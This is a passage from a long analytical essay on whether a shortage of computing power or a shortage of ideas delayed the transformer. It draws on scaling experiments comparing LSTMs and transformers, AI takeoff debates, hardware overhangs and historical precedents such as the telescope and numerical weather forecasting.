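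Limits on text length could have biased the result in either direction. The MIT passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformers little chance to use distant text. But during training, the LSTMs could learn only from connections up to 32 tokens back, a setting the team took from a well-regarded 2017 LSTM study.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did not vary the training text, so they could not measure how much better data contributed. They may also have missed some gains that depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts keeps growing with compute. One study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

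### What a researcher in 2012 could have seen

One of the GTX 580 cards used to train AlexNet, running at a third of its peak speed, would have taken about five hours to do 10¹⁶ operations. At that scale, the formula already gives the modern transformer a sevenfold advantage over the LSTM, a bigger saving than any found in the ablations. At about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the compute used to train AlexNet, the advantage is 21-fold for the modern transformer and about 19-fold for the retro one.

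If the curves held at smaller scales, the LSTM would be ahead only below about 10¹³ FLOP, which the card could perform in about seventeen seconds. The transformer's advantage was therefore already large at the scale of 2012. It would have been useful then, so the growth of that advantage since 2012 cannot explain why nobody was using the transformer at the time.

The transformer's advantage might still have been easy to miss. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the fitted curves give a loss of about 5.3 for the LSTM and 4.7 for the transformer, a difference of 0.6. LSTM researchers routinely used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising the text. Gundlach and colleagues found that this setting alone changed the loss of one of their LSTMs by the same amount, from 5.9 to 6.5. With one bad setting, a transformer could therefore have looked no better than an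 LSTM. Even the retro transformer contains parts that nobody had in 2012, such as layer normalisation.

By 2017 the advantage had grown to about 77-fold, too large for a few mistakes to hide. This dependence on scale supports a weaker form of the timing claim, which is that growing compute made the transformer harder to overlook.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Later work on recurrent networks suggests that the transformer was not the only design that could have replaced the LSTM. If a recurrent network calculates its gates from the current token alone, without also using its previous output as the LSTM does, it knows all of them before it starts. Writing u for the new material that enters the store, two consecutive steps are

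c₁ = f₁c₀ + u₁ and c₂ = f₂c₁ + u₂,

and substituting one into the other gives

c₂ = (f₂f₁)c₀ + (f₂u₁ + u₂).

The two steps combined now have the same form as a single step, so a computer can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,000 steps in a row.

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, relies on this kind of merging, and so do the stripped-down LSTMs that researchers proposed in 2024. The xLSTM, Sepp Hochreiter's redesign of the LSTM, also has a version whose gates do not depend on earlier output. That version replaces the LSTM's small store with a grid that holds keys and values, much like Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks.

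In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared this design with transformers, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and between 2 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. They report that the xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. The compute it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, unlike that of attention. Hochreiter co-wrote the study, so the design was tested by people with a stake in it. But the study's largest models are more than 200 times the size of the largest at MIT, and the results give no sign that recurrence itself must fall behind.

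So the MIT experiments measured the weakness of one recurrent network from the 1990s. At least two kinds of design can make good use of billions of parameters, which supports premise 3 a little, since a search with several possible solutions depends less on luck. The dates support it less, because the xLSTM did not appear until 2024, even though merging steps takes only simple algebra and Google had enough compute for a transformer by 2014. The xLSTM's designers also had seven years of experience with transformers to draw on, which people trying to replace the LSTM in 2014 did not have.

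### Better data

Other evidence suggests a smaller role for network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the designs on the different collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP a run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a laboratory could gain from new text without changing its model.

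The training text changed a great deal in that time. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a separate program trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their factor of 3.7 leaves out the switch from the LSTM. The two studies agree that the design has improved only modestly since then. Patel and Han did not train an LSTM, so it is unknown how much the better text would have helped one. But filtering web pages helps any network that learns from them, so some of the progress since 2019 would probably have come even with a different design.

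Patel and Han think their numbers understate the value of work on models. They think its main benefit was letting laboratories use more compute at all, because larger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect careful filtering of training text matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. Both effects would make design more important at the scales companies actually use.

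### Counting inventions

How fast methods appear to have improved also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

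The halving time of eight months may therefore reflect a good deal of spending on existing inventions. Ho and colleagues considered this possibility by trying versions of their statistical model in which the exponents could differ. These versions predicted new results almost as well as the one they chose, so their data cannot settle the matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also warns against being reassured when separate estimates agree on halving times of six to eight months, since they may be measuring different things.

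Some forecasts nonetheless treat better methods as a simple multiplier on compute. One example is *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy. Its documentation lists the failure to capture differences between scales as a limitation.

This affects premise 3. If a single design change produced most of the gain, there has been only one success of that size in the eleven years since 2012, which is little evidence for predicting another. If useful inventions had instead arrived steadily over that period, it would be reasonable to expect the next one soon.

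### Recognising a method before it pays

Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find. In its example, nobody has invented the transformer by 2026, and then somebody builds a very bad one. They would still notice that it beat the LSTM, because it might be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. This supports the argument from the transformer, because large computers can then make up for a lack of insight.

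But researchers have to reach the right scale before they can see such an advantage. Suppose a new method matches today's transformers at 10²² FLOP, and its gain grows with compute at the rate in the formula above. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would be 13 times as efficient. A team that tried it at 10²⁰ FLOP would find it needed 3.6 times as much compute as the transformer, and would probably drop it.

Small tests can also be too encouraging. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The same article suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would have been a waste of time, although someone might have had the idea then.

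Researchers can try to get around this by testing a method at several sizes and checking whether its loss falls faster than the old method's. Gundlach and colleagues did this with eight graphics chips and three days of computing, and found that the transformer had the steeper curve. But they knew which design to test, and their total could still be wrong by a factor of seven or more in one direction and ten in the other. A team with an unproven method would have to pay for a series of runs in which the method did worse than the transformer, then decide from how fast its loss fell whether to pay for a much larger run.

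## Was computing power what held the transformer back?

The evidence supports only part of premise 2, the claim that a lack of compute held the transformer back. Hardware available at least five years earlier could have trained the 2017 translation model, but people didn't yet have the design. Faster chips also helped people find the design, though, so the transformer probably would have come sooner if the chips had.

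### Necessary conditions, complements and constraints

Electricity is necessary for training a transformer, but it was not a binding constraint, because cheaper electricity in 2012 would not have brought the transformer any sooner. According to premise 2, compute was the only binding constraint, so more compute would have brought the transformer sooner, and more of anything else would not have.

Compute and ideas are also complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. A laboratory with a thousand times more chips in 2015 would have gained something by training LSTMs on them, and far more by training transformers. It is therefore easy to credit compute or ideas alone for what both achieved together.

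Let H be the date when hardware is good enough for an invention, and I the date when somebody has a working design. The invention arrives at the later of the two:

T = max(H, I).

For the translation model, the hardware was sufficient by about 2012 (H) and the ideas were available in 2017 (I). If the two dates are independent, having the hardware by 2008 would not have brought the transformer any sooner, but having the ideas by 2012 would have brought it five years sooner. In that case, a lack of ideas held the transformer back, and premise 2 is false.

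But the dates may not be independent, because researchers find designs by running experiments. Suppose it takes five years of experiments on adequate hardware to find the design, so that I = H + 5. If the hardware had arrived four years earlier, the transformer would have too. If better researchers had needed only three years of experiments, it would have arrived two years earlier. In that case compute mattered a great deal but wasn't the only factor, so premise 2 is half right.

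### The dispute since 1955

Since before the field had a name, AI researchers have argued about whether a lack of computing power holds it back. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They allowed that computers might be too slow to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", and blamed people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

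They were wrong, at least about neural networks. The IBM 704, one of the fastest computers of the time, could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. Training the smaller 2017 transformer takes about 10¹⁸ operations, which would have taken an IBM 704 about 2.6 million years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite side in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. A robot's vision program used about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave Moravec an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.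 He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. Nvidia's H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, although it is not cheap and its operations are not quite the same as his instructions. Moravec also argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers' computers do, which is close to premise 3. He noted that between 1960 and 1990 falling prices had given researchers more computers rather than faster ones. A typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, and he thought this explained much of the slow progress of those decades.

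Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers in chess, go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computers got faster.

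Sutton's essay, often quoted to support the view that compute is all that matters, is about which methods win, not how soon people find them. Its lesson suggests that both the LSTM and the transformer would beat hand-written rules of grammar, because both are general methods that learn from data. It gives no reason to expect the transformer in 2017 rather than 2012 or 2025.

### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

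One way to separate compute from ideas is to imagine having one without the other. This thought experiment came up on LessWrong under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post looking back at a 2008 debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks or hours, and the economist Robin Hanson doubted it. The post's author thought Hanson was right about one central trend, because modern deep learning began when people applied old methods more vigorously, and algorithms without huge compute had achieved almost nothing.

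A commenter disagreed, arguing that if someone had sent a shipment of H100 chips back to 2008, people might have invented transformers a little faster and more cheaply. If someone had instead sent back the 2017 paper and some later documentation, the commenter expected people to get far quickly. Once they knew what to run, they would have used the hardware they had or bought more. The commenter guessed that they could have had a model like GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, working in less than a year.

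That guess is optimistic but not absurd. GPT-J trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The GTX 280, a leading gaming card of 2008, had a peak speed of about 0.93 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, about 1,500 cards could have trained GPT-J in a year. The cards would have cost roughly a million dollars at retail. Connecting them would have added to the cost, and they would have worked together badly because each had only 1 gigabyte of memory. Four of the cards could have trained the smaller 2017 translation model in about nine days if the work had divided evenly.

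The two shipments fill in two cells of a table, and actual history fills in the others.

| | Chips of 2008 | Chips of the 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods of 2008** | Small networks that most researchers ignored | Much better image recognition within a few years; large LSTMs that waste most of their compute |
| **Methods of the 2020s** | A good translation system within weeks; a small GPT in a year or two, for millions of dollars | Today's language models |

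Nobody can run the whole experiment, but later work gives some idea of the results in the two imaginary cells. The MIT experiments with LSTMs used an old method on new chips. By their formula, an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP matches a transformer trained with 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is slightly less than nanochat used for a model as good as GPT-2. Eight H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed could do 10²² operations in seven weeks. So researchers in 2008 with modern chips and modern training text might have built an LSTM nearly as good as GPT-2. However, this estimate extrapolates the formula 100,000-fold beyond the data behind it, and it would be hard to keep the chips busy with an LSTM.

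Karpathy tested the effects of newer hardware and newer methods separately on a much smaller network. In 2022 he reconstructed a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. (A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over an image.) Training took LeCun's team three days on a workstation, but took Karpathy about 90 seconds on a laptop. His version had an error rate of 4.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 1989. He then kept the same data and nearly the same network but trained it with modern methods, and the error rate fell to 1.6 per cent. New hardware had made the old method faster but not much more accurate. The new methods would have reduced errors even in 1989, though training would have taken longer.

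But faster computers help people find methods. In a year of nonstop training, LeCun's workstation could have finished about 120 runs, and Karpathy's laptop could finish 350,000. Someone with the laptop in 1989 could have tried thousands of variations and might have found some of the modern methods.

The LessWrong commenter thought this advantage was smaller than it looks, arguing that researchers spent much longer deciding what to try, writing code and interpreting results than waiting for the computer. Suppose researchers spent a quarter of their time waiting between 2008 and 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Infinitely fast computers would then have saved three of those twelve years, or six if researchers had spent half their time waiting. This calculation leaves out the benefit of experiments that nobody could otherwise have afforded, such as the large runs in which the transformer's advantage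 is clearest.

The commenter also argued that if compute had been the main constraint, the richest companies and governments would have controlled the best models. Instead, any technology company with enough expertise could usually raise the money to build models nearly as good. By 2023 the commenter accepted that chips had become scarce, mainly because so many people wanted to use the finished models.

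The post's author replied with the example of AlexNet, which was new in the amount of computation it used. Its inventors had not invented convolution, backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters) or the simple on-off function it applied to each signal. The author asked what important method had ever worked without a lot of computing power, but admitted to preferring the 2017 paper to the chips.

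Both can be right because they refer to different breakthroughs. The main ideas in image recognition came before hardware was fast enough to make them work, whereas in language the hardware was good enough for a good transformer before anyone had thought of the design.

### When hardware runs ahead

In a hardware overhang, existing hardware could support much better performance than known methods get from it. Translation had a hardware overhang from 2012 to 2017, though nobody could have known it at the time.

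Chess gives a clearer example, because people can run new programs on old computers. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would match Deep Blue on a 486 personal computer from 1994. So three years before the match, an ordinary desktop computer was powerful enough to play at the champion's level, but no program at the time could make it do so.

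IBM won anyway by using more hardware. Compute and ideas were partly substitutes in chess. Either a better program or a faster machine could have beaten Kasparov sooner, so neither was the only thing holding chess computers back.

In an overhang, there is already enough computing power for a breakthrough that has not yet come. Overhangs give mixed support to the argument that computing power and money will soon bring human-level AI. They make a sudden advance possible, because a new method can spread as soon as someone publishes it, without waiting for better chips. But they are also periods when sufficient computing power was not enough by itself to produce the breakthrough.

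### GPRNN-3

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. Christiano did not count the move from the LSTM to the transformer as a jump, because he thought the measured effect was too small.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments. He had hardly ever seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and thought this was because larger ones stopped improving much. He imagined a world without transformers, in which OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent network called GPRNN-3. The results disappoint, everyone goes back to small models, and Google, Facebook and the Chinese labs never start their own large projects. People conclude that language modelling is a mature technology that needs either a new approach or decades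 more compute.

The MIT formula makes the disappointment plausible. It implies that to match a transformer trained with GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 12,000 times as much. That is ten orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM in the experiments used, so the figure is hardly an estimate. But even if the real factor were a hundred times smaller, OpenAI could not have afforded GPRNN-3 in 2020.

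If Gwern is right, nobody would have paid for the compute that went into GPT-3 if the transformer hadn't existed. In that case, more compute depended on a better idea, which reverses the cause and effect in premise 2.

Christiano answered that nobody can observe the alternative history "by simply looking", because what would have happened depends on what other research people would have done. He asked what exactly Gwern was removing from history. Would attention have stayed obscure after 2014, or would it have been widely used without anyone thinking to use it alone? Christiano allowed that, depending on the answer, Gwern might be right about the consequences, but he was less interested in a scenario he considered implausible than in what had actually happened. Another commenter was puzzled because they had understood Gwern to believe that most designs perform alike at large scale and that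 recurrent networks might have needed only minor changes.

Companies had been willing to pay for large recurrent networks, including Google's translation ensembles of 2016. In January 2017 Shazeer and colleagues described recurrent networks with a mixture of experts between the LSTM layers and up to 137 billion parameters, although the network used only a few of the experts for each word. So efforts before the transformer were not quite as modest as Gwern supposed. But none of these networks showed the broad abilities that later made GPT-3 famous.

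Gwern's strongest evidence was that nobody had found a better recurrent network. But once the transformer worked, researchers had little reason to look for a replacement, so the lack of one over the next four years is weak evidence about whether they would have found one if they had needed it. Recurrent designs that train in parallel have since done as well as transformers, though their inventors could learn from transformers.

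Another LessWrong post, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, argues that transformers are not special. Darcey, a graduate student in language processing, replied in a comment that if slightly better designs were easy to find, people would have found them already. This is a good reason to think that improving on the transformer is hard, but it doesn't show that matching it was hard in 2017, when several groups were already working on parallel networks.

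Gwern himself has suggested that the design was within reach. His web page *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would start from n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of the few words before it, and build up to the full transformer in logical steps. He complains that existing tutorials make the transformer seem to have "dropped out of the sky". The path he proposes starts from familiar methods, though it may have been hard to see in advance.

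So researchers probably needed some way to process long texts in parallel without losing track of earlier words, but not this particular one. Without the Google team, finding a way might have taken another year or two, and researchers would have put their compute into large models only after that.

### Progress as a series of S-curves

In the same period, Gwern described progress more generally as "stacked sigmoids", in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, rises fast and levels off. Each method follows such a curve, and the overall trend stays smooth only if a new method takes off before the old one levels off. Gwern was answering Matthew Barnett, who had shown that the GPT models roughly continued an existing trend on a standard test of language modelling. Gwern argued that the trend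 did not explain the progress, since it would have stopped if nobody had found the next method.

This makes it harder to infer premise 3 from a smooth trend. A steady ten-year trend might depend on two or three inventions that each arrived just in time, and extending it assumes that another will too. Compute can grow smoothly because companies know how to build more chips, but they have no comparable procedure for producing the next invention.

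Christiano answered this kind of worry by pointing to low investment. Astral Codex Ten reports that he attributed surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human go player in 2016, to a lack of interest. He thought that if more people had been working on go, they would have filled in the steps between the earlier programs and AlphaGo. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that rapid progress at go was possible because there had been extremely little investment in it.

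Too little investment is therefore another possible reason the transformer didn't arrive sooner. Google had the chips and the attention mechanism in 2014, but few people were trying to replace recurrence. If twice as many had tried, they might have needed two years instead of three. That would count against premise 2, but it would support the wider argument, because many more people work on AI now.

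Compute and methods may also have improved together because they share causes, such as the growth of internet companies or how quickly researchers learn from one another. Google, for example, could afford both the chips and the transformer's eight inventors. The transformer and its hardware would then have arrived close together even if neither had caused the other. This explanation would have to account for why computing improved so much faster than most other technologies that share those causes.

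### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that suits no existing machine looks like a failure, and researchers may abandon it for decades. Hooker compares this with the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which all happy families are alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Likewise, a method can fail for lack of any one thing it needs.

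Hooker's main example is the convolutional network. Researchers had combined it with backpropagation by 1989, but the processors of the time did one operation after another and were slow at the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Graphics processors, which were designed for video games, were much better at it. Hooker mentions a Google team that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

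This is good evidence that a lack of computing power can hold a good method back. The method researchers had in 1989 would have succeeded sooner with better chips. It also shows that the kind of chip matters as well as the total amount of computing power, because the same number of operations can be easy on one kind of chip and nearly impossible on another.

Hardware still favours some ideas over others. According to a later article from SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, today's chips are exceptionally good at multiplying grids of numbers, and any idea that needs something else is a high-risk long shot. The transformer mostly multiplies grids. If the component still missing from human-level AI does too, abundant chips will help people find it. If it needs a different kind of calculation, such as constant small changes to its own connections,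 the money now going into data centres may be spent on the wrong machines.

### Why winners look punctual

The hardware lottery affects how to read the timing claim, because the transformer's designers chose a method that suited the chips they had. A design made for the chips of 2016 will seem to arrive soon after the hardware that supports it. If the chips had been different, a different design might have won, and people might now say that it arrived as soon as computers were ready.

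Successful methods also tend to look as if they arrived promptly because we can measure a lag only after it has ended. Suppose ten methods all became feasible in 2012, and researchers will make the first one work after 3 years, the second after 6, and so on up to 30. The average lag is 16.5 years. But by 2026 only four have appeared, with lags of 3, 6, 9 and 12 years, an average of 7.5. Anyone who studied only those four would underestimate the average lag by more than half.

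The example assumes a fixed set of methods that all became feasible at once, so its numbers only illustrate the effect. Correcting for it would require knowing which good methods remain undiscovered. Looking at older hardware helps a little, because methods that take a long time to discover have had more time to appear. But fewer people were working on AI the further back we look, so the older record is less informative about a field with today's resources.

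### How long other methods waited

Earlier AI breakthroughs seem to have come from about two to more than twenty years after adequate hardware became available. The hardware dates in this table are rough and depend on what counts as success.

| Method | Idea published | Hardware adequate | Success or wide use | Years from idea | Years from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for photographs | 1989 | 2008–2010 | 2012 | 23 | 2–4 |
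| LSTM | 1997 | by 2009 | 2015–2016 | 18–19 | at least 6 |
| Chess at Kasparov's level on a desktop PC | 1950 | by 1994 | by 2020 | up to 70 | up to 26 |
| Transformer for translation | 2014 | 2012 | 2017 | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning models | 1992 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 32 | 2–4 |

The convolutional network comes closest to what premise 2 describes. The basic method had existed for two decades when it won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, and suitable graphics cards had become available only a few years earlier. But data had been missing as well as compute. Researchers first released the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and without it the winning network, AlexNet, would have had far less to learn from.

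The LSTM took longer to be widely used. Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber won handwriting-recognition contests with LSTMs in 2009, so hardware was already good enough for some practical jobs. Google adopted the LSTM for voice search in 2015 and for translation in 2016. The delay was partly due to hardware, because speech and translation need larger networks than handwriting does. It was probably also because few researchers took neural networks seriously before AlexNet.

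For chess, 1950 is the year Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose moves by searching ahead. The 26 years in the last column are an upper limit, because programmers reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer at some unknown date before Hippke's estimate. They had little reason to hurry, because desktop computers had become so much faster by then that nobody needed a 1994 model to play well.

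Reasoning models are the most recent case and the most relevant to Harth's argument. They learn by reinforcement. The model writes out its steps, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Ronald Williams published a basic version of the method, REINFORCE, in 1992. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024.

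The method needs a language model that already succeeds some of the time, because a model that never gets a right answer never earns a reward. In January 2025 researchers at Berkeley showed that the model need not be very large. They took one with 3 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and for less than $30 trained it to solve number puzzles by checking and revising its attempts. Alibaba had trained the series on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the original model took at most

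6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

about the same as GPT-3. By that standard the compute was available in 2020, four years before o1. Alibaba's training text was much better than anything OpenAI had in 2020, however, and included a great deal of mathematics. If the technique really needed a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, the lag was only two years.

These cases give premise 3 some support. In the two most recent, the wait after adequate hardware was two to five years, and far more people were at work than in the 1990s. But the table contains only successes, and the value of I could easily have been different for each of them.

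### Data as a rival explanation

Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) that both sides of the old dispute had overlooked the role of datasets. He listed six AI breakthroughs and compared the date of each with the dates of its main algorithm and main dataset.

| Breakthrough | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
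| Deep Blue (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson quiz program (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet image recognition (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player (2015) | 23 | 2 |

The AI breakthroughs Wissner-Gross reviewed came, on average, about 18 years after their key algorithms were proposed but less than 3 years after their key datasets became available. He inferred that a lack of good data might have held AI back more than a lack of good algorithms, and that collecting data might be the quickest way forward.

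He chose the six cases himself, and most had several algorithms and datasets he could have counted instead. People also tend to build a dataset when they think a problem is nearly solvable, so a new dataset may signal that a breakthrough is close rather than cause it. And his averages leave out hardware, which improved enormously during each long wait for an algorithm to succeed.

The transformer does not fit his pattern very well. It came three years after both its German training data and the use of attention for translation, which date from 2014, and data in some form had been available for much longer. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the delay in translation. It could explain the delay in a missing component if that component has to learn from something nobody has recorded, such as the private reasoning of experts over months of work.

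### Where the clock starts

Harth asked how long the transformer took to invent, and the answer depends on which wait one wants to measure.

| Starting date | What had happened | Years until 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop began AI research as a field | 61 |
| 1997 | The LSTM gave researchers a sequence model to improve on | 20 |
| 2012 | Researchers were using graphics cards that could have trained the translation model | 5 |
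| 2014 | Attention worked in a translation system | 3 |

Counting from the gaming cards of 2008 gives another possible answer, nine years. Each answer is a valid measurement, but mistakes come from using one date for the transformer and a different one for the missing component.

The 61 years from 1956 to the transformer include a period when nobody could have trained a useful one, so they are a poor measure of how hard it was to think of. Starting from 2014 gives the most hopeful precedent, a wait of three years, but by then researchers had the central mechanism working in a product-sized system. To apply that wait to Harth's thought assessor, a forecaster would have to point to a comparable mechanism that already works. Knowing that something is missing is a much earlier stage. Researchers knew that recurrent networks had trouble with long texts in the early 1990s, about 25 years before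 the transformer.

Under the premises, L should be counted from 2012, because it is the time between adequate hardware and a working method. Counting from 2012 has a drawback too, because people worked out that date afterwards, from the finished transformer design. Nobody can do the same for a component that has no design, so nobody knows whether hardware adequate for it already exists.

This is a problem for anyone who believes both that a lack of compute held the transformer back and that compute is now abundant. If today's hardware is already sufficient for the missing component, then something other than training compute is holding that component back, and the transformer would be a poor precedent for it if premise 2 is right. If today's hardware is not sufficient, the precedent may fit, but compute is not yet abundant.

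There are two reasonable replies. The hardware may have become sufficient only in the last few years, in which case the transformer's history would lead us to expect a short wait. Or computing power for research may be scarce, so that more chips would bring the missing component sooner even though a single training run is already affordable. The component might even have been published already, in a paper that everyone regards as a failure because there was only enough computing power to test the idea at small scale.

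## What other hardware-enabled breakthroughs do and do not show

Premise 3 predicts that researchers will find whatever is still needed for human-level AI about as soon as compute allows. The transformer is a single invention, and the other methods that followed adequate hardware come from the same field. Inventions in other fields give the premise some support. Astronomers saw sunspots within three years of the first telescopes, and the first aeroplane flew about ten years after engines became powerful enough. But people had steerable two-wheelers for nearly half a century before pedals caught on, and programmers ran a slow calculation for more than a decade on computers that could have run a far faster method.

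### What a case must have

A case is useful only if we can date when the equipment became good enough without relying on the date of the breakthrough. If we say engines became good enough for flight in 1903 because the Wright brothers flew that year, the lag between adequate engines and flight is zero by definition, and it would still have been zero if they had flown in 1953.

To support a claim, a case must also be one that could have turned out against it. Every invention fits the claim that "inventions come when the time is ripe", so no invention is evidence for it. The claim that "somebody will fly within ten years of building an engine as strong for its weight as a bird's muscles" could have turned out false, so the history of flight can test it.

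A good precedent also starts from a similar position. When the equipment arrives, people may already have a complete method that they could not run before, or they may have only a problem they want to solve. Nobody has a method for building Harth's thought assessor, so a method that existed for years before a machine could run it is a poor guide to how long the assessor will take.

### The telescope

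In autumn 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a device for seeing distant things as if they were near. Within weeks another Dutchman claimed the same invention, and the government refused the patent, partly because too many people already knew how to make one.

Discoveries followed quickly. Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope in England in the summer of 1609, a few months before Galileo drew it in Padua. Galileo first saw moons of Jupiter on 7 January 1610, and Simon Marius in Germany later claimed that he had begun recording them the next day. By the spring of 1611 Harriot, Galileo, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner had all seen spots on the Sun, apparently independently.

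To see these things, observers only had to point the telescope at the sky and believe what they saw, without designing anything further. People discovered some of GPT-3's abilities in a similar way, by trying it out. The telescope is an encouraging precedent if human-level AI needs only larger models, but a weaker one if it also needs a component that somebody has to invent.

Even after telescopes made a planet visible, recognising it could take a long time. Galileo's notebooks show that he marked Neptune as a star in December 1612 and noticed a month later that it seemed to have moved. Astronomers did not recognise it as a planet until 1846, after Urbain Le Verrier had calculated where to look.

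The telescope itself may have come late. Spectacle-makers had sold convex lenses since the late 1200s and concave ones since the 1400s, and a simple telescope needs one of each. The historian Rolf Willach argues that the earlier lenses were too uneven to work well in a telescope, and that the decisive step was to cover all but the centre of the front lens with a ring of card.

The electron microscope took much longer to lead to a breakthrough in biology. Ernst Ruska developed the first prototype in 1931, according to DW's *Chemistry Nobel Prize*, a report on the 2017 award to Joachim Frank, Richard Henderson and Jacques Dubochet for methods of imaging biological molecules in frozen samples. Electron beams damage biological samples, and the microscope's vacuum dries them out. In the early 1980s, half a century after Ruska's prototype, Dubochet's group learned to protect samples by freezing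 water so fast that no ice crystals form. Sharp images of most molecules came only later, with better detectors.

### Weather forecasts that waited for a computer

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather. He divided the atmosphere into boxes and used the laws of physics to work out how the air in each would change. As a test, he spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the pressure over part of Germany had changed during six hours in May 1910. He calculated a rise of 145 hectopascals, around a seventh of normal air pressure, but the real pressure had hardly changed. He estimated that it would take 64,000 people to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened.

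This idea needed more than faster machines, because a fast computer in 1922 would only have reached the same absurd answer sooner. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation and found that most of the error came from small imbalances in the starting measurements. After he smoothed the measurements, the predicted change was less than 1 hectopascal.

Richardson's method had a second flaw, which would have ruined a longer forecast. In 1928 Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that calculations of this kind can go wrong if a wave crosses more than one box in a single time step. If the boxes are Δx wide and the fastest wave travels at speed c, the step Δt must satisfy

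cΔt ≤ Δx.

Sound travels at about 300 metres a second, so boxes 200 kilometres wide need a step every 11 minutes. Weather systems move at perhaps 30 metres a second, which would allow steps of nearly two hours. In 1948 the American meteorologist Jule Charney worked out equations that leave out the fast waves and keep the slow ones.

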